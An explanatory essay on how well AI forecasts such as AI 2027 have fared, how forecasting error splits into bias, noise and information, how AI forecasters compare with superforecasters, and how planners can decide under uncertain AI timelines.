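In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, with 75% as their main figure. Progress had probably sped up, but they had also dropped some predictions from the grading. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had been mostly on pace. The two omissions affect the figure in opposite directions, and without a regrading of the original list nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65% to 75% reflects faster progress.

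The authors rated the scenario's account of mid-2026 as its weakest part. In it, the Chinese government recognises the importance of AI, brings the country's laboratories together and directs computing power to them. That had not happened. OpenBrain's security could also stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, whereas the authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were secure even against current AI agents. The estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was much closer, as one index put the gap at about four months.

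Lifland and Kokotajlo's group made its largest error on public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The group wondered whether it should have picked a different one, because AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year before. But replacing a measure after a forecast has failed on it makes almost any forecast look better. A reader replied that the survey was more trustworthy than the group's impression, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The group accepted that outsiders should trust the survey more.

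A score below 100% can also mean that events moved faster than an author expected. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, which implies only about 40% of the scenario's pace. Events were ahead of that pace even in February. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario and moved their dates earlier.

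### Single predictions

Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report (2026) is a useful comparison because it contains separate predictions instead of a story. Each year Benaich and his colleagues publish about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grade them publicly a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

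These results look mediocre next to a coin toss, but that is a poor baseline because most of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing. Always predicting the usual outcome would have scored well. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether the forecasters were overconfident.

Many of the failed predictions got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This counted as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Other predictions, such as one about Apple and AI that runs on phones, named the right trend but the wrong company.

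A scenario makes many claims, each with the same problems. If it made 20 independent claims as hard as these, each with a 48% chance of being fully right, all 20 would come true about once in 2.5 million attempts.

### Technical and political forecasts

Some readers take the records of Kokotajlo's two scenarios to suggest that forecasters can predict technology but not politics. Nardo (2026) makes this case in *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market). Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by taking trend lines seriously when the future of AI was mostly a technical question, but that it now depends increasingly on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. No trend line shows how Democrats will come to think about the dangers of AI, or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

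The contrast is weaker than it looks. Nardo's list of "mostly technical" successes includes AI companies' revenue, which is economic, and companies' efforts to shape what chatbots say about their feelings, which are at least partly cultural. Neither list includes the prediction of export controls, which was political and came true early.

All four failures that Nardo lists from the 2021 essay concern propaganda, persuasion, censorship or the division of the internet. They follow from one assumption, that powerful people would soon use AI to change opinions on a huge scale, so they are closer to one wrong judgment than to four. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the assumption was wrong. He told Collier that the effect might be negligible, or might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

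The State of AI Report offers a rough independent test. Its authors sorted most of the predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic:

| Topic | Number graded | Success rate, with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

Policy predictions did slightly better than research predictions, but policy and geopolitics together score 55%, while research and hardware together score 56%. These figures don't support Nardo's claim, though with only ten political predictions, chance could easily hide a real gap of 20 points.

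Technical claims could also look more accurate than political ones because they were easier to get right. Some technical claims in AI 2027 were nearly certain. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies write rules for their models' behaviour was already accurate when they published it. A divided internet with a Mormon email service was a much bolder guess. Spicer tried to allow for this by rating each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. Every claim he marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. But he didn't compare technical and political claims of equal difficulty, and he said the technical ones were more accurate after skimming the list.

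Vague wording also affects the comparison, because a grader can check a training run against a number but has to judge whether "the hype is building" or whether the internet has split into territories. People who grade their own predictions therefore have more room to be generous about politics and culture, which would make the contrast look smaller than it is. Lifland and Kokotajlo do not seem to have been especially generous, since they chose the less flattering of their two averages.

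Hindsight creates a different bias, because people choose which scenarios to grade after seeing what happened. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story for a workshop where other people were writing such stories too, and readers return to his because so much of it came true. Both scenarios in Nardo's comparison also have the same lead author. Todd found that most other forecasters have recently underestimated the technology. The evidence therefore shows that one forecaster was unusually good at anticipating the technology, which doesn't mean it is easy to forecast.

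Nardo adds that forecasts have become less precise. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a single story covering the next five years. AI 2027, written by a team in 2025, looked only two or three years ahead and still gave wide ranges of dates and two endings. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics, but the later team may just have been more careful about stating its uncertainty. AI 2027's individual claims are nevertheless more precise than those in the 2021 story, with dated figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores.

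There is still good reason to expect politics to be harder to predict, because a few people's choices can decide the outcome and there is seldom a trend to extend. Nardo also has a stronger case that politics now matters more, because the dates Lifland and colleagues publish assume no deliberate slowdown. Anyone who wants an actual date has to forecast the politics separately.

### What a scenario can show when its details are wrong

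Kokotajlo's story could have been useful to readers in 2021 even if they ignored every detail about Diplomacy and the Mormons, because it got the broad order right: first chatbots, then models that write out their reasoning, then agents that use computers. Someone planning a business or a safety programme around useful AI agents in about 2025 would have been well prepared, although Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would train those agents.

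Writing a scenario can also test whether a belief makes sense. Kokotajlo says that when people work through a future step by step, they sometimes find that an outcome they had dismissed follows naturally, or that they can't explain how one they had expected would happen. He thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only when he reached that part of the story. He correctly predicted that companies would first train chatbots to give dull denials. He also predicted that users would push for more interesting answers, but he now thinks he overestimated market pressure, because Anthropic seems to have had its own reasons for letting its Claude models discuss the question more openly.

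A concrete story also makes disagreements easier to find. Two people who both expect a "fast takeoff" may have different events in mind, and they will notice this sooner if each writes down what happens in every year. When events differ from the story, readers can see which assumption failed. For example, Chinese laboratories stayed independent in 2026, which counts against AI 2027's account of the Chinese government but is little evidence about how quickly models improve.

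But a coherent scenario can still leave out an ordinary obstacle. Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 people would play video games with their AI assistants, since developers already knew how to train AI to play them. He now says he should have roughly calculated the cost. A model has to process a constant stream of images to follow most games, which is very expensive, and the feature would have brought in little extra revenue.

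## Improving forecasts and deciding without precise ones

Many forecasting errors are harder to fix than Kokotajlo's about video games, and the right remedy depends on what causes them.

### Bias, noise and missing information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts and explains them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

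| Forecaster | Forecast for two heads |
|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% |
| Has seen the first toss | 0% or 50% |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% |

The third forecaster has a bias, a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. The last one's forecasts are noisy, because they vary in ways unrelated to the outcome. The forecaster who has seen the first toss gives equally varied answers, but these reflect real information.

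Satopää and colleagues applied this model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, eliminating noise would have lowered a typical comparison group's Brier score by about half, and eliminating bias would have lowered it by about a quarter. Nobody could have eliminated all of the remaining quarter, because that would have required perfect information, including knowledge of events that hadn't happened yet.

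To improve the forecasts, the organisers gave some forecasters a tutorial on probability, let some debate their forecasts in teams, and each year brought the top 2% together as superforecasters.

| Comparison | Brier score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
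| Trained teams and superforecaster teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The percentages are the fitted model's estimates of reductions in the first group's expected Brier score, and they add up to less than the actual improvement. The organisers designed the training to correct biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. The last row partly reflects selection, because the organisers chose superforecasters for their performance but assigned training and teams at random. Even superforecasters became slightly biased in the last ten days before a deadline, when they gave probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that these forecasters were taking a risk in order to finish first.

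Averaging many people's forecasts is the cheapest remedy for noise. If everyone shares a bias b, and each person also has independent noise with a standard deviation of s, then for n people:

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

If forecasters share a bias of 10 percentage points and each has noise of 20, one person's forecast is typically off by about 22 points. Averaging 25 people's forecasts reduces the typical error to 11, and adding more people can't bring it below 10.

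Averaging is also a poor way to combine information. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and Ana sees only that the first toss was heads, while Ben sees only that the second was. Each forecasts a 50% chance of two heads, so their average is also 50%, but if they shared what they saw, they would know that both tosses were heads. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information.

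Shared bias seems to be the more serious problem for AI benchmarks, since even the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were too low. Starting from a trend line or reviewing one's own past errors addresses this bias more directly than recruiting more forecasters. However, with so few independent outcomes, it is hard to tell bias from bad luck.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can read far more than a person can, and developers can average many runs, so these systems might forecast more accurately than people have. They have improved fast. In late 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025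 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically detectable difference between several AI systems and superforecasters by July 2026. The projection was therefore a few months too late at most. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to score higher than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, though only slightly. The institute considers the results more consistent with equality than with AI being better.

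Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but teams did much better than individuals in the tournament, which supports its point about working alone. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

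Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on questions from prediction platforms, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. The benchmark's own basic models score about 51 on its index without the price, barely better than an uninformed guess, and 68 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged.

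Those index figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous author's analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. This standard is demanding because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, whereas entrants had been shown the price from ten days earlier. On the published leaderboard, though, three-quarters of entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

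Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both pass a test without the correction, and leaving it out is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

A system that forecasts less accurately than the market may still add information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues report that their system did worse than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but that combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone.

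The most recent comparison of AI and human forecasters, Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), matched a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, probably because many of the weaker systems made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

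AI systems therefore seem to have roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions, but not clearly surpassed them. Their more immediate advantage may be that they can answer thousands of questions quickly and revise the answers every day.

### Whether general skill carries over to AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics. They did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, and Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

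One possible reason is that habits that improve geopolitical forecasts can hurt AI forecasts. In the tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied, only about 19% of questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups expected change too often, so forecasters could improve by expecting it less. On AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly, the same habit would have made forecasts worse.

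High scores on general forecasting benchmarks may be just as poor a guide to how well an AI system judges AI progress. ForecastBench covers stock prices, Wikipedia statistics and football, and half of its market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Such questions rarely require a forecaster to decide whether a trend has changed.

It is therefore better to test forecasters on AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use its panel to find the people who are most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro. The panel's views vary widely. A quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on that benchmark by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. But picking the best of several hundred forecasters after a few correlated questions partly selects for luck.

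### What a forecast is worth to a decision

Fortunately, many decisions don't require an accurate probability. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, so it makes sense to act when:

p > C/L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 10, the threshold for acting is 10%. Estimates of 15% and 60% both justify the precaution, so there is no need to settle which is right. The difference between 5% and 15% is much smaller, but it changes the decision because only 15% is above the threshold.

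The forecast with the better Brier score can therefore be the more harmful one. If the true probability is 15%:

| Forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Choice | Added to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | Act | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | Act | 0 |
| 5% | 0.01 | Don't act | 0.5 |

The 60% forecast would be the expensive mistake for someone whose precaution cost 4. Their threshold would be 40%, so if they believed the forecast, they would pay 4 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5. Readers of a published forecast have different thresholds, so accuracy is worth more to them collectively than to any one of them.

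The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. A planner who would prepare for that event at a probability of 0.5% or higher would do so under either forecast, and one who requires 20% would do so under neither. The disagreement matters to a planner with a threshold of 5%, who would prepare only under the experts' forecast.

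The rule also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%, and a 15% risk no longer justifies it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, points out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. It recommends asking forecasters what would happen under each policy. Two officials given the same answers may still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently or have different budgets.

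### When the date matters

A precise date matters most when preparations expire. Suppose an electricity company can hire emergency staff for a year for $1 million, to prevent a $10 million loss from an AI-assisted attack. If it expects one attack in the next 20 years, equally likely in any year, the chance in the first year is 5%. Hiring staff for that year would then save $500,000 on average, which is less than they cost. If it expects the attack within four years, the chance rises to 25% and the average saving to $2.5 million, so hiring is worthwhile.

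Suppose the company could instead replace its insecure software, which takes two years, costs 1 and gives lasting protection. Postponing the start by a year might save 0.05 in interest, but it would leave the company exposed for a third year. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of an attack in that year is below 0.5%. Forecasters whose median dates are 2029 and 2035 could easily agree that it is higher. For slow, lasting preparations like this, a rough range of dates is often enough.

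### Planning for several futures at once

Planners can also look for an option that does tolerably well in many futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, called robust decision making, and described it in a 2003 book. Analysts test a plan in many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it and test it again. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would.

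A small example, with costs in arbitrary units, shows how this works:

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 40 | 28 |
| Expandable programme | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Crash programme | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The expandable programme is never far from the best choice. If progress can only be slow or fast, it also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast progress is between 11% and 75%. People who disagree widely about that chance can therefore still agree on the programme.

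The method's weakness is that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added one in which the expandable programme cost 200 and the crash programme still cost 12, the crash programme would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely that future was. But leaving that future out would mean treating its probability as zero. The analysts also can't include a future that depends on a discovery nobody has imagined.

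#### Triggers

Planners can also decide in advance what to do when AI reaches a certain level. The RAND report suggests that they abandon their longer timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

Such triggers can fire too late. Suppose a safeguard has to be ready when the 50% time horizon reaches 160 hours, or about a month of work. Preparing it takes six months, and test results arrive two months after a model does. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 4.7 times in those eight months, so the trigger has to be set at about 34 hours. The best models had passed that level by November 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, a trigger at 72 hours would be early enough. Planners who use triggers therefore still have to forecast the pace of progress to choose the level.

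Officials also have to choose which measurement to use. RAND's first trigger might fire within months of November 2026 if they use METR's tests, but it could take much longer if they rely on OpenAI's figures for its internal work. The second trigger is even harder for outsiders to check. RAND notes that AI companies are in the best position to track how much of their research is automated, but may not want to share the results.

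Anthropic's policy partly avoids the delay because the company's expectation of faster progress is enough to meet its threshold. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a company under commercial pressure may find reasons to expect less progress.

#### Short forecasts and rehearsals

Planners can also rely on short-range forecasts and update them often. The RAND report warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and recommends following several indicators continuously, much as financial traders do. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat older questions, such as one about AI's effect on society by 2040 that it asked its panel in its first survey, in summer 2025, and again in 2026.

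Frequent updates don't help if the response takes longer than the warning they give. Kokotajlo earlier expected an Automated Coder in late 2029. A government that trusted that date and needed two years to prepare might have planned to begin in late 2027, but he now expects an even more capable system that year. Reacting to every update is also risky, because some changes are only noise and a programme that keeps changing course may never finish.

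A scenario can serve as a rehearsal even if nobody knows how likely it is. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND recommends treating rapid AI progress the same way. It also warns against planning mainly for futures that seem comfortable. The risk is that people rehearse the details of one scenario. Officials who practised with AI 2027, for example, might have prepared to negotiate with a single leading company and then found several companies almost level. Varying the number of companies, the order of events and the source of the danger between exercises reduces this risk, but each extra exercise takes time and money.

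RAND's report adds that preparations for demanding scenarios often prove useful in easier ones. This is plausible for skills such as coordinating an emergency response, but less convincing for expensive equipment or strict rules. The crash programme, for example, is costly if progress is slow.

### The dispute over probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can count past car accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to trust the resulting numbers.

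A good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem, because scores are a poor measure of how well someone judges rare events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.00008. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens. About 300 such events would all have to not happen before there was serious doubt about the 1% estimates.

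Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine, especially when the restrictions are burdensome, as with a ban on releasing open models. An expert's probability isn't such a reason if nobody can explain how the expert arrived at it.

The usual reply is that every policy assumes some probability, whether or not anyone states it. By the cost-loss rule, refusing to spend 1 to prevent a loss of 1,000 makes sense only if the risk is below 0.1%. Officials who reject all estimates and do nothing act as if the risk were that low, with no better evidence than their opponents have for a higher number. Stating a probability at least lets others challenge it.

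This reply is correct, but a choice shows only which side of a threshold somebody's estimate is on, so it can't justify an estimate of 3% over one of 10%. The reply also doesn't answer the political argument, since officials may have to make an assumption that they can't justify to others.

The cost of a policy determines how much the dispute matters in practice. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both estimates support a measure that would fully prevent this loss if it costs less than 0.38% of the loss, and neither does if it costs more than 3%. Many inexpensive measures, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, are also useful against ordinary harms. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help across a wide range of futures.

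When a measure costs between 0.38% and 3% of the loss, the choice depends on the estimates that officials distrust. They can look for a cheaper or reversible version and spend money on evidence that would narrow the range of estimates. If they wait for that evidence, they are relying on the lower estimate until it arrives.
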